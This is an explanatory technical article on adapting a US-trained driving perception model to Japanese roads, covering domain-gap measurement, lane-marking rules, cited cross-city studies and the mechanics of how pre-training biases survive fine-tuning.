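# Adapting pre-trained driving perception models to new countries, and finding the blind spots they inherit

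## What a perception model carries from one country's roads to another

A driving perception model is a neural network that turns images from a vehicle's cameras into a description of the surrounding road. Self-driving systems rely on such models, as do driver-assistance systems, which help a human driver steer or brake. The description usually covers four things. The model puts a box around each object (a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian) and gives it a class and an estimated distance. It traces lane lines as curves and labels their colour and pattern. It locates and classifies signs and traffic lights. It also marks the free space, which is the road surface the vehicle could move onto without hitting anything. Separate software, called the planner, uses this description to compute steering and braking, although in some newer systems one network does both perception and planning.

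The network's *backbone* turns each patch of an image into features, which are lists of numbers that respond to edges, textures, wheels or the outline of a person. The later layers turn those features into boxes, curves and classes. If g is the backbone and h is the later layers, the output for an image x is h(g(x)), so the later layers can use only the image information that the features contain.

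Developers train such a network in two stages. In *pre-training*, the first, large training run, the model learns general visual features. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a smaller set of data from the new task or place. They may let every weight in the network change, or they may use a *frozen backbone*, keeping the backbone's weights fixed and training only the later layers. The *source domain* is the roads and conditions of the first training, and the *target domain* is the roads and conditions developers are adapting the model to.

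Fine-tuning an existing model is preferable to training a new one mostly because it costs less. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery*, describe large-scale test drives in each new country as expensive and slow, and somebody must then label the footage. They followed the usual order in their own experiment, pre-training a traffic-sign detector on German roads and then fine-tuning it for Poland, Sweden and France. Asphalt, tail lights and pedestrians look much the same in Warsaw as in Berlin, and a model trained from scratch would have to relearn them from the small local dataset. However, a fine-tuned model can also keep assumptions it learned from its first country.

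The example used throughout is invented. A company has pre-trained a camera-based model on footage from US highways, nearly all of it from multi-lane roads with a median. To sell the system in Japan, it fine-tunes the model on a smaller labelled set from Tokyo city streets. The company states an *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work. This ODD covers surface streets in central Tokyo at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, without snow.

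Before fine-tuning, the engineers run a *zero-shot test*, which measures the model's performance in the target domain before it has trained on any labelled data from there. If the model traces 95% of lane lines correctly on US highways and 78% in Tokyo, the *domain gap*, the difference in performance between source and target domain, is 17 percentage points. But the test changed both the country and the type of road, from highways to city streets, so some of the drop might well appear in Chicago too. The average also doesn't show where the errors are, so the engineers need results for *slices*, subsets of test cases that share a describable condition, such as yellow lines at night in rain.

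### Five kinds of difference

The conditions for a perception model can differ between two countries in the appearance of the roads, the objects present, the side people drive on, the camera position, and the meanings of signs and markings.

The stop sign changes appearance, from a red octagon in the United States to a red triangle, point down, with white lettering in Japan. The American yield sign has that same triangular shape, so a model that relies on shape could report "yield" with high confidence. This is worse than reporting nothing if the planner responds by slowing when it should stop. The Nippon.com article *Hit the Brakes* adds that many auxiliary signs in Japan carry only Japanese text. Signs also differ between neighbouring countries. Wu and colleagues point out that warning signs have a yellow background in Poland and a white one in Germany. Japanese warning signs, however,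 are black on yellow like American ones, and the example model may do rather well on them from the start.

Some road users will be new to the model. The Japan Automobile Federation's *Traffic Rules in Japan* describes the two-step right turn, in which a bicycle or moped goes straight across the junction, turns on the spot at the far side and waits there. US highway footage would contain almost no mopeds standing side-on to traffic at the corner of a junction. It would also contain few streetcars, which have their own signal in Japan. Hokkaido Police warn foreign drivers that a green arrow beside a red light lets cars proceed, but a yellow arrow is for streetcars only.

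Driving on the left mirrors the layout of the scene. Navy Region Japan's *Driving Book 2026* (2026), written for American personnel, places the passing lane at the far right, next to the centre line, whereas on a US highway it is at the far left. Any pattern a model has learned from US roads about where oncoming or faster traffic appears in the image is therefore reversed in Japan.

The camera may also be mounted at a different height, which distorts distance estimates if the network judges distance by where an object meets the road. On a flat road, a level camera at height h with focal length f (in pixels) records a point on the road at distance d as f·h/d pixels below the horizon. Suppose the network learned to convert this offset into distance with the camera at 1.5 m, and the company then mounts it at 1.2 m on a smaller car. The network's estimate becomes d × 1.5/1.2, so it places a car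 20 m ahead at 25 m. The error is dangerous because the vehicle has less room to brake than the network estimates. An engineer can remove it by supplying the true camera height to the model, without new labels.

*Changed meaning* means that the same sign or marking requires a different reading in the target domain. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift. If x is an image and y is its correct label, changed meaning alters p(y|x), the correct label given the image, whereas a new sign colour or kind of vehicle alters p(x), how often different images occur. Under concept shift, a model can misread a sign in the new country because it accurately learned what the sign means in the first.

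### Yellow and white lines in the US and Japan

Road markings are the clearest example. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Part 3 Markings* (2023), part of the national manual on traffic control devices, reserves yellow lengthwise lines for separating traffic travelling in opposite directions, marking the left-hand edge of a divided highway or one-way road, and setting off reversible lanes and two-way left-turn lanes. A line between lanes that run the same way must be white. A road authority can forbid lane changes by painting a double solid white line, as the Federal Highway Administration's *Example of Solid Double White Lines Used to Prohibit Lane Changing* (2009) illustrates.

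A national order sets Japan's rules on signs and markings, and Nishitokyo City reproduces it as amended to February 2012. Marking 102, a yellow centre line, prohibits drivers from crossing onto the right-hand part of the road to overtake. Marking 102-2, a yellow line between two marked lanes, prohibits drivers in either lane from moving into the other, though a one-sided form applies to drivers in one lane only. Ordinary centre lines and lines between lanes are white.

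| Function of the line | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Divides opposing traffic; drivers may cross to overtake | Broken yellow | Broken white |
| Divides opposing traffic; drivers may not cross to overtake | Double solid yellow | Solid yellow or solid white |
| Divides lanes in the same direction; drivers may change lanes | Broken white | Broken white |
| Divides lanes in the same direction; drivers may not change lanes | Double solid white | Solid yellow |
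| Marks the edge of the roadway | Yellow on the left of a divided highway, white on the right | White on the outer edge |

More recent police material is consistent with the order, though some of it is incomplete. Kanagawa Police's *Pavement Markings*, updated in July 2023, lists "Lane change prohibited" among the regulatory markings. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department tells drivers never to cross solid yellow lines. A National Police Agency leaflet mentions only that drivers must not cross the line when passing another vehicle, so an engineer using only the leaflet could miss the lane-change rule.

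The example model cannot use colour or width to distinguish the Japanese line that forbids lane changes from an American yellow line. An American line of normal width measures 4 to 6 inches (about 10 to 15 cm), and the Japanese order sets 10 to 15 cm for the line that forbids lane changes. The American manual does not permit a single solid yellow line as the centre line of a two-way road, and on the source domain's highways such a line nearly always marks the left edge of the roadway, with a median beyond it. In Japan, the model may therefore mark the yellow line as the edge of the road, or classify the next lane as oncoming when its traffic is going the same way.

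The vehicle might still behave correctly. It would stay in its lane, as Japanese law requires, and would pass a test that checked only its path. The white centre line is more dangerous. A model trained on American roads would interpret a broken white line as separating lanes that run in the same direction, so on a two-lane Tokyo street the planner could treat the oncoming lane as available.

The company also can't count on recorded traffic to teach a model the rule, because at some intersections the recordings would include many violations. Gunma Prefecture's *規制標示「進路変更禁止」の注意喚起表示の新設について*, a notice on advance warnings for the no-lane-change marking, includes weekday counts from two Tokyo intersections in early 2021. At Iriya, 411 vehicles changed lanes inside the prohibited stretch before the trial warnings went in, and 18 did so under one of the two designs on trial. At Nishi-Azabu, the count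 fell from 122 to 17.

What a perception model carries to a new country depends largely on its labels. Some developers have the model report a road marking's appearance ("solid yellow") and leave the meaning to the planner, while others have it report the marking's function ("boundary with oncoming traffic"). With appearance labels, the model's output can be correct in both countries while the planner applies the wrong rule. If the labels describe function, the error is in the perception model, and the company must relabel its data to correct it.

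### Four sources of failure

If the fine-tuned car changes lanes across a solid yellow line during a test in Tokyo, there are four possible causes.

The fault may be *inherited from pre-training*. On a US divided highway the solid yellow line is always the leftmost, so its position predicts its colour, and the backbone may have formed only weak features for colour. If the Tokyo training set contained plenty of yellow lines between lanes and the model still labels them white, the company probably has an *inherited blind spot*. This is a kind of input that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and still gets wrong afterwards because of what pre-training taught or omitted. The remedies are a different starting model, or fine-tuning that also updates the backbone's weights.

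Alternatively, fine-tuning may have caused the fault. The pre-trained model may have traced wet lines at night quite well in the zero-shot test, then lost the ability because the company collected nearly all its Tokyo footage on dry days. Losing an ability of the pre-trained model through fine-tuning is called *forgetting*. In that case, replacing the pre-trained model would waste money. The engineers need to change the fine-tuning run, for instance by mixing some of the older data back in.

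The case may also be *missing from both datasets*. The one-sided form of the Japanese marking does not occur on US highways, and the Tokyo footage might not contain any examples. The company can collect some or narrow the ODD to exclude the streets where the marking occurs.

Finally, the system may have detected the line correctly but *not applied the local rule*. The perception model detects a solid yellow line in the right place, but the planner lacks the Japanese rule that forbids the lane change. The engineers have to correct the planner's rules, because more images will not help.

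*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) offers some evidence that failures to apply local rules are common, at least in vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in six countries and did not tell the models which country each scene came from. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 97.0% of the perception questions correctly for the United States and 16.4% for Japan. When the researchers added the relevant traffic rule to the prompt, the score for Japan rose to 82.4%. They also sorted a sample of errors by hand. For another model, InternVL3-8B, they attributed 84% of the errors on Japanese scenes to a failure to apply a local rule, often in scenes the model had recognised.

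The text of the rule evidently reveals part of the answer, so not all of the jump in scores shows that the models read the scene correctly. With the rule in the prompt and no image, InternVL3-8B still scored 65.5% across all countries and tasks, compared with 61.0% with the image and no rule. These are also question-answering models, so the 84% can't be assumed to apply to the perception model in a production car.

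An engineer must keep more than the final test score to tell the causes apart. If the perception output was correct, the fault is in the rules. If it was wrong, the engineer can check the zero-shot result on the same slice. A pass before fine-tuning and a failure after it indicate forgetting. If the model failed both times, the engineer can check whether the local training data contained the case, and can train a *control model*, which has different pre-training or none and is fine-tuned on the same local data. If the data contained the case and the control handles it, the original pre-training is suspect. If the control also fails, the local data may be too thin, and a new backbone would probably not help.

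## Measuring the drop in a new country before fine-tuning

The zero-shot test has to cover every slice of the data the company will examine later, because its results are the baseline for telling whether the model forgot something during fine-tuning or inherited a blind spot from pre-training. The engineers must choose the images and comparisons carefully, since a poor choice can hide most of the drop or lead them to attribute it to the wrong cause.

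### Splitting the data by place

Machine-learning teams often split a dataset at random, for instance training on 80% of the images and testing on the other 20%, but with driving footage this makes the score too high. A camera takes many nearly identical pictures as the vehicle passes through a junction. Some land in the training set and others in the test set, so the model can score well by memorising the junction. Engineers should instead assign whole places to one set or the other. They should split by city when comparing countries, and by district or route within Tokyo, with no street appearing in both the fine-tuning set and the test set.

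A dataset with many images can still cover very little driving. For *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving*, Alimov and Meiramkhanov (2024) drove one car with a dashcam around Almaty, Kazakhstan, and labelled 1,844 images. They sampled ten images per second, so the set covers about three minutes of driving. They reserved about a fifth of the images for testing and trained nothing on the rest, so the split did no harm in their experiment. But a team that fine-tuned a detector on the remaining images could be testing it on images taken a tenth of a second after the ones it was trained on.

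Training and testing on the same mix of cities hides even more of the drop in a new one. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. A planner trained on both cities had an average path error of 0.69 m on test drives from both. The same kind of planner, trained only in Boston, had an error of 5.86 m in Singapore.

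### The error ratio and the choice of test sites

Let E(a→b) be the error of a model trained in place a and tested in place b. Naeinian and colleagues define the *error ratio* as

R(a→b) = E(a→b) / E(a→a)

A ratio of 1 means the error did not change, and a ratio above 1 means it grew. The example model's error on lane lines rises from 5% on US highways to 22% in Tokyo, so the ratio is 4.4. The company should report both error rates with the ratio, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.44% also gives 4.4 and would matter much less.

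Two test sites are too few to separate the effect of the country from that of the road type. Suppose the model traces 95% of lines correctly on US highways and 84% on city streets in Chicago. The change of road type within the United States then accounts for 11 of the domain gap's 17 points, leaving 6 for the differences between Chicago and Tokyo. Footage from a Japanese expressway would check this calculation. If the model scores about 89% there, 6 points below its score on US highways, the effects of country and road type roughly add up. If it scores 80%, they don't, and the engineers should look for something about Japanese roads that lowers the score more on expressways than on city streets.

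Ideally, the company would also train one model per place and run each on every test set. It has only one pre-trained model, but it can at least train a second on its Tokyo data. If the second model also fails on a fifth of the lines in the Tokyo test set, the cause may be a hard test set or poor labels.

### Boston and Singapore

Naeinian and colleagues tested both directions with LAW, a planner that predicts the vehicle's path over the next three seconds from camera images. Its backbone was a Swin Transformer, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They measured the average distance between the predicted path and the one the vehicle took, and how often the predicted path led to a collision. Each city's test set contained about 25 minutes of driving.

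| Trained in | Tested in | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.60 m | 0.32% |
| Boston | Singapore | 5.86 m | 6.19% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.87 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore | Boston | 1.11 m | 0.62% |

Transferring from Boston to Singapore raised the path error by a factor of 9.77 and the collision rate by a factor of about 19. In the opposite direction, the path error rose by a factor of only 1.28.

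Part of this contrast arises because the ratio's two errors come from different test sets, so a difficult target city raises the ratio even if the model transfers well. Singapore does seem to be the harder test, since the planner trained and tested there had an error of 0.87 m, compared with 0.60 m for the planner trained and tested in Boston. Dividing instead by the error of the planner trained in the target city removes this effect. The Boston planner's error in Singapore was then 6.7 times the local planner's (5.86/0.87), and the Singapore planner's error in Boston was 1.9 times the local planner's (1.11/0.60). The two directions still differ a great deal, though by less than the published ratios suggest.

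Naeinian and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to traffic conventions. Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left, and they suggest that models trained on right-hand traffic degrade more. But the side of the road changes in both directions of transfer, so that change alone cannot explain an asymmetry. The asymmetry also did not hold for every backbone. They tried a larger network pre-trained on ImageNet with I-JEPA, a label-free method in which the network predicts the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. When they let that backbone's weights change during training, the ratio was 6.12 from Boston to Singapore and 7.67 from Singapore to Boston. When they froze the weights, the ratios were 9.78 and 1.11, respectively. They trained each model only once, so it is unclear how much of the difference another run would reproduce.

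Their second experiment covered four cities and used NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates short stretches of driving from recorded trips. It combines collisions, leaving the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress into one score, where higher is better. The planner here was TransFuser, which takes both camera images and laser measurements. These are its scores with an ImageNet-pretrained image backbone:

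| Trained in | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The Boston planner's score falls from 73.3 at home to 41.5 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The planner trained in Singapore scored only 41.0 there, possibly because it had just 5.8 hours of training data, compared with 12.1 hours for Boston and 72.7 for Las Vegas. Within the US, the Boston planner scored about 20 points lower in Pittsburgh than at home, and slightly higher in Las Vegas. An assessor who saw only the Boston planner's scores in Boston and Singapore would have attributed the drop to the change of country, although it has at least two other possible causes.

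### A favourable result for pre-training on driving images

Naeinian and colleagues also replaced LAW's backbone with networks they had pre-trained without labels on nuScenes driving images. With one of these, a frozen I-JEPA backbone, the planner trained in Boston had an error of 0.79 m there and 0.95 m in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20. The collision rate fell from 0.65% in Boston to 0.49% in Singapore. They conclude that pre-training on driving images makes a planner more robust to a change of city.

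The other runs support this conclusion much less. The backbone with the favourable result used rectangular images that kept the scene's original proportions. With square images, the same method and network size gave errors of 0.61 m in Boston and 4.05 m in Singapore, a ratio of 6.64. The rectangular version also did poorly when the planner trained in Singapore, with errors of 2.50 m in Singapore and 3.50 m in Boston, compared with 0.87 m and 1.11 m for the original Swin planner. If pre-training on driving images were enough to close the gap, image shape and training city should not matter this much.

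The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its supplementary results give the favourable planner's error in Boston as 1.38 m, not 0.79 m. That would make the ratio 0.69, which would mean the planner predicted paths better in Singapore than in Boston, where it was trained.

The backbone may also have learned from Singapore's streets before the test. Naeinian and colleagues pre-trained it on "nuScenes driving sequences", and nuScenes covers both cities, but they do not say that they left Singapore out. If it was included, the test would still be zero-shot in the sense used here, because the planner had no labelled data from Singapore, but it would not show how the planner copes with an entirely new city. Pre-training the same backbone on Boston footage alone and repeating the test would show this. The example company may likewise pre-train on unlabelled Tokyo footage, but it should then keep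 the streets in its test set out of pre-training too.

Some of the paper's control models make the role of pre-training still less certain. Naeinian and colleagues trained the larger network from random weights, and its error from Boston to Singapore was 3.64 m. The same network, pre-trained with I-JEPA on ImageNet and fine-tuned throughout, had an error of 3.61 m. From Singapore to Boston, the error was 0.68 m without pre-training and 5.60 m with it. These are single runs, so they hardly prove that pre-training does harm, but they give the company good reason to train a control model before it attributes good or bad results to the backbone.

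### How a poor score at home improves the ratio

If the error rises by Δ between the source and the target, the ratio is

R = 1 + Δ / E(a→a)

For the same drop in percentage points, the ratio of error abroad to error at home is closer to 1 when the error at home is larger. If one model gets 5% of lane lines wrong at home and 15% abroad, and another gets 30% wrong at home and 40% abroad, both lose 10 points, but the ratio is 3 for the better model and 1.33 for the worse one.

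This happened in the Boston and Singapore experiment. After training in Singapore, a planner using DINOv2, another network pre-trained without labels, had an error of 3.69 m there and 3.80 m in Boston, a ratio of 1.03. Its error rose little in Boston because it had never learned to plan well in Singapore. Its ratio is better than the Swin planner's 1.28, but its error in Boston was more than three times the Swin planner's.

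The ratio is also unreliable when the error at home is very small. With a collision rate of 0.3%, for example, a few extra collisions in either city can change the ratio a lot, so the company needs enough test cases before it draws conclusions from the ratio. A sensible rule is to set a maximum error in the target domain first, discard any model that exceeds it, and use the ratio only to study the models that remain.

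### Planning errors and perception errors

LAW and TransFuser output a path, which can be wrong even when perception is correct. A planner that learned to keep right in Boston could recognise every car and line in Singapore and still steer into oncoming traffic. It could also choose a safe path that differs from the driver's, which the test on nuScenes would count as an error.

In Singapore, the Swin planner was off by 3.55 m one second ahead and 8.14 m three seconds ahead. A traffic lane is roughly 3 to 3.5 m wide, so choosing the wrong lane would not explain all of the error, and the planner probably misjudged speed or turning too. An engineer can't tell from the path error whether poor features from the backbone were the cause, and has to score the boxes, lines and signs directly.

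In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured both perception and planning in a vision-language model, using driving videos they collected from 63 countries and regions. They fine-tuned the model on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other groups: Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and the rest of the world. It correctly classified 83% to 84% of the important road users in every group but chose the right driving action in only 12% to 13% of cases. The same type of model scored 86% and 30% when fine-tuned and tested on samples from all regions. Recognising road users therefore seems to transfer much better than deciding how to drive, but the comparison is rough because the test sets differ and the results don't include a score in China for the model fine-tuned on Chinese samples.

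In another test, Wang and colleagues trained the model only on countries that drive on the right and tested it on countries that drive on the left. It classified 90.5% of road users correctly, more than the model trained on all regions did on the mixed test set. Changing sides is unlikely to have improved recognition, so the left-hand test set was probably easier. They report that the change hurt planning more than perception, which is encouraging for the example company because its model only has to describe the road. But their group for Japan and Korea combines left-hand and right-hand traffic, so its scores don't measure performance in Japan alone.

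The labels in this dataset also limit what an assessor can learn about blind spots. Wang and colleagues used an existing detector, YOLO11s, to find and classify the road users, and another network to estimate the distances. If YOLO11s misses a moped waiting side-on at a junction, the dataset has no label for it, and a model under test will not score lower for missing it too. The company can use automatic labels to look for large drops cheaply, but people should label the test images for the slices where it suspects a blind spot.

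### Objects and signs by class

An average over all objects mostly reflects the most common class. In the Almaty dataset, 9,286 of the 10,198 labelled objects are cars and only 34 are motorcycles, so a detector could miss every motorcycle and its overall score would barely change.

Alimov and Meiramkhanov ran three detectors, exactly as released, on the Almaty images. They counted a detection as correct if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the labelled box was at least 0.5. The IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They combined the share of detections that were correct and the share of objects found into an F1 score. RT-DETR scored 0.672, YOLO-NAS 0.526 and YOLOv8s 0.458. These are averages over five recordings, but the figures for the fourth and fifth exactly repeat those for the first and second. Counting each set once lowers the averages to 0.648,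 0.490 and 0.423, in the same order.

These scores do not measure a domain gap, because Alimov and Meiramkhanov did not run the detectors on comparable footage from a source domain. RT-DETR's score ranged from 0.517 to 0.900 across recordings from the same city, so weather, light or traffic could account for much of the shortfall. The company can avoid this problem by recording Chicago and Tokyo with the same camera and matching the footage by time of day and weather.

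Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison between countries, using traffic signs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, they assembled TS-1M, a set of about 1.27 million sign images in 454 categories. They chose ten existing sign datasets as targets, nine of them from single countries. For each of those nine, they removed the dataset and every other training image from the same region, fine-tuned the models on the rest, and tested them on the target. The table gives the percentage of signs that three of the models classified correctly. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are image networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and CLIP is pre-trained on images paired with text.

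| Country held out of fine-tuning | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 95.1 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Germany | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Russia | 93.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| China | 92.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Iran | 91.4 | 91.9 | 94.5 |
| United States | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Turkey | 90.2 | 93.0 | 97.7 |
| Slovenia | 85.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Poland | 84.6 | 86.2 | 97.2 |

ResNet50 averaged 89.0% over all ten targets and 92.6% on the main test set, for which the training data covered every region. The two figures come from different test images, so the 3.6-point difference is only a rough estimate of the drop. The loss is modest, very likely because the models had trained on signs from many other countries. The example model has trained on signs from only one country. Some fine-tuning on traffic signs, whatever their country, seems necessary, since CLIP named only 6.6% correctly without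 it.

CLIP's lead of more than 12 points over ResNet50 in Poland is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues removed Polish images from the fine-tuning data, but they could not control which images CLIP was pre-trained on, and those may have included Polish signs. They also note that the models differ in architecture and pre-training data, so the advantage may not come from the text.

These accuracies are too optimistic for a car on the road because Zhao and colleagues used signs already cropped from their images, so a sign that a detector would have missed never counts as an error. Japan is also not among the targets. Accuracy varied by class even on the main test set. ResNet50 classified 92.6% of images correctly, but its accuracy averaged 86.3% when every category had equal weight, and it was 83.8% on images from categories with fewer than 40 test examples. A Tokyo test that only measures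 accuracy across all signs together could miss a complete failure on the red triangular stop sign.

Breaking results down by class requires labels that mean the same thing in both countries, because a difference in labelling can otherwise look like a failure of the model. *ROAD-Waymo* (Khan, Teeti and colleagues, 2024) provides such labels for Britain and the United States by applying the scheme of ROAD, an earlier Oxford dataset, to Waymo Open footage from American cities. The scheme gives each road user a type, an action and a location relative to the recording vehicle. An "incoming lane" carries oncoming traffic, whether it lies to the left or the right, so an engineer can train a model on footage from Oxford and test it on footage from Phoenix without redefining the labels. Khan and colleagues also checked the labels against 251 logical rules (for example, a traffic light cannot be red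 and green at once) and corrected 6,276 track annotations.

Scenes can differ in difficulty even when they are labelled with the same categories. An Oxford frame has 5 labelled road users on average, compared with 16 in Phoenix and 15 in San Francisco, partly because Khan and colleagues labelled distant road users. A detector trained in Oxford could do worse in Phoenix because the frames are crowded and many of the objects are small. The engineers can check for this by comparing frames with similar numbers of road users at similar distances.

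### Lane markings need their own test

None of these experiments scored lane markings, so the company cannot use them to estimate how well a model's reading of line colour or function carries over from the United States to Japan. Accuracy on road users or signs is a poor substitute, because a model could score well on those and still misread the solid yellow line.

The engineers therefore need to score each line separately for position, appearance and function. Suppose the Tokyo test set contains 10,000 stretches of line, and 400 of them are solid yellow lines between lanes running in the same direction. The model traces 360 of the 400 in the right place, labels 330 of those as solid and yellow, and classifies 310 as the left edge of the roadway. It locates and describes most of the yellow lines correctly but gets their function wrong. Yellow lines make up only 4% of the total, so failing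 on all of them would lower the overall score by at most 4 points.

Before the test, the engineers must also decide what counts as a correct answer. The American label set may have no class for a yellow line that forbids lane changes, in which case the model cannot label the line's function correctly, however well it detects the line. The engineers should record this as a missing class and judge the model's visual features by how well they capture the line's position and appearance.

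### Finding the cause of a drop

Yan Wang, Xiangyu Chen and colleagues (2020) measured and explained a drop in 3D detection accuracy in *Train in Germany, Test in the USA*. They tested detectors, which place three-dimensional boxes around cars, across driving datasets that included the German KITTI dataset and several American ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the country changed, mainly because cars are larger on average in the United States.

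Size matters so much because of how detections are scored. In three dimensions, the IoU compares volumes, and tests for cars often require an IoU of at least 0.7. Suppose a detector has learned that a car is about 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and it places a box of that size exactly at the centre of a car measuring 4.8 by 2.1 by 1.8 m. The box has a volume of 9.4 cubic metres and the car 18.1, so the IoU is 0.52 and the test records a miss, even though the detector located the car's centre perfectly.

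To check this explanation, the researchers resized the cars in the training data to match the average size in the target country and trained the detectors further on it. This recovered much of the lost accuracy and required only the average dimensions of local cars, with no labelled scenes from the target country. Because the roads, weather and traffic in the data were unchanged, the recovery was good evidence that car size had caused much of the drop.

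The example company could do the same with distance. Japan's kei cars, a legal class of small car, are at most 1.48 m wide. If the model estimates distance from a car's apparent width and assumes a real width of 1.9 m, it will estimate that a 1.48 m wide kei car 20 m away is 25.7 m away. A camera mounted lower than in training can produce a similar error, but it would affect cars of every size. The engineers can correct the camera height first and measure again. If the distances to ordinary cars are then right and those to kei cars are still too long, the model is probably still using the typical car width it learned from American data.

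## Why a fault can survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model in response to its errors on the local training images. If a fault causes no errors on those images, training has no direct way to correct it, and the fault can remain even if the model's overall score improves a great deal. In the zero-shot test, the example model may have classified solid yellow lines as the left edge of the roadway. Whether it still does so after fine-tuning depends on which lines appear in the Tokyo images and which weights the company allows to change.

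### The linear case

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, derive the mechanism for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of features and w the list of weights, the classifier's probability that a label applies is σ(w·x), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training on one image whose correct answer is y (1 if the label applies, 0 if not) changes the weights from w to

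w − η(σ(w·x) − y)x

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The part in brackets is a single number, so every update is a multiple of the input x. Fine-tuning can therefore add to w only some combination of the training inputs. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the *span* of the inputs. If a direction v is at right angles to every training input, w·v has the same value after fine-tuning as before. Salman and colleagues define a bias as a direction for which |w·v| is large, meaning that the output is very sensitive to it.

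Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves many directions unchanged. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so 20,000 images can span at most 20,000 dimensions. A linear classifier fine-tuned on raw pixels would keep its old weights in the other 130,528 or more dimensions.

Suppose a linear classifier estimates the probability that a line is the left edge of the roadway from two features, "yellow" and "solid", each 1 or 0. After training on US highways, it has a weight of 3 on yellow, a weight of 1 on solid and a constant of −2. The company then fine-tunes it on Tokyo images that contain only white lines. The yellow feature is 0 in every image, so the gradient for its weight is (σ − y) × 0 = 0, where σ is the predicted probability and y is the correct label, and the weight stays at 3. The weight on solid rises to 2, because a solid white line often marks the left edge in Japan, and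 the constant falls to −2.2.

| Type of line | Probability of "left edge" before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Broken white | 12% | 10% |
| Solid white | 27% | 45% |
| Solid yellow | 88% | 94% |

After fine-tuning, the classifier handles Tokyo's white lines better, but it is more confident in its mistake about yellow ones. The weight on yellow did not change, but the score for a solid yellow line rose because the line is also solid.

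Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, barely helps. In its decoupled form, where the shrinkage is separate from the gradient, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay rate. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, the share left after 10,000 steps is

(1 − 0.0001 × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The weight on yellow falls from 3 to 2.97. Developers usually combine this form of decay with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step individually. Adam's updates can fall outside the span of the inputs, but a weight whose gradient is always zero still gets no update from Adam. A weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way can move by about 0.0001 per step, or about 1 over the same run, compared with the 0.03 that decay removes from the weight on yellow.

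Adding yellow lines to the training set may correct only part of the fault if the lines all come from similar places. Suppose that every yellow line in the new images has reflective studs along it, and no white line does. The features "yellow" and "studs" then take the same value in every image and get identical updates. If the score of these lines must fall by 3, training lowers each weight by 1.5. The model now classifies every yellow line in its training set correctly, but half of the original weight on "yellow" remains and still affects the score of yellow lines without studs.

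### Why deep networks follow this only roughly

A deep network's response to yellow comes from many weights, most of which also respond to other things. In red, green and blue values, white is (1, 1, 1) and yellow is (1, 1, 0). Yellow is the sum of a grey part, (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), and a remainder, (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). White lines alone would produce updates along the grey part, and Tokyo's taxis, signs and shopfronts would produce updates along the remainder. So the weights that respond to yellow will change even if the training images contain no yellow lines. But fine-tuning on those images never penalises the network for classifying a yellow line as the edge of the road, so any improvement on that error is incidental.

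If the backbone is frozen and the last layer is trained by plain gradient descent, the linear argument applies exactly to that layer, with the backbone's features, g(x), as its inputs. However, developers often discard the old last layer and train a new one, as Salman and colleagues did when they fine-tuned ImageNet models. This removes the old weight on yellow, but a fault can return through the features. Suppose that the backbone has a feature that responds to both kerbs and yellow lines, because both marked the road's edge in its pre-training footage. Tokyo has many kerbs, so the new layer learns to use this feature as evidence of an edge. Yellow lines also activate the feature, so the new layer will count them as evidence of an edge too.

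The last layer can correct this only if some of the backbone's other features distinguish yellow lines from kerbs. Training on enough labelled yellow lines will then make the layer use those features. If the backbone produces the same features for both, no amount of training on the later layers will separate them. Full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change, can alter the backbone's features.

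### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues measured how much of a fault survives fine-tuning in real networks by planting one. They borrowed the method from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images so that the model misclassifies any image containing it. They put a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, left the labels correct, and pre-trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. They then fine-tuned it on other image collections, such as photographs of birds, flowers, food and cars, none of which contained the square.

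To test the result, they added the square to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong:

P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y)

Here C is the classifier and T adds the square. Because a square may hide part of the object and confuse any model, the same test was run on a control model pre-trained on unmarked ImageNet. The difference between the two models' results shows how much of the planted fault survived fine-tuning.

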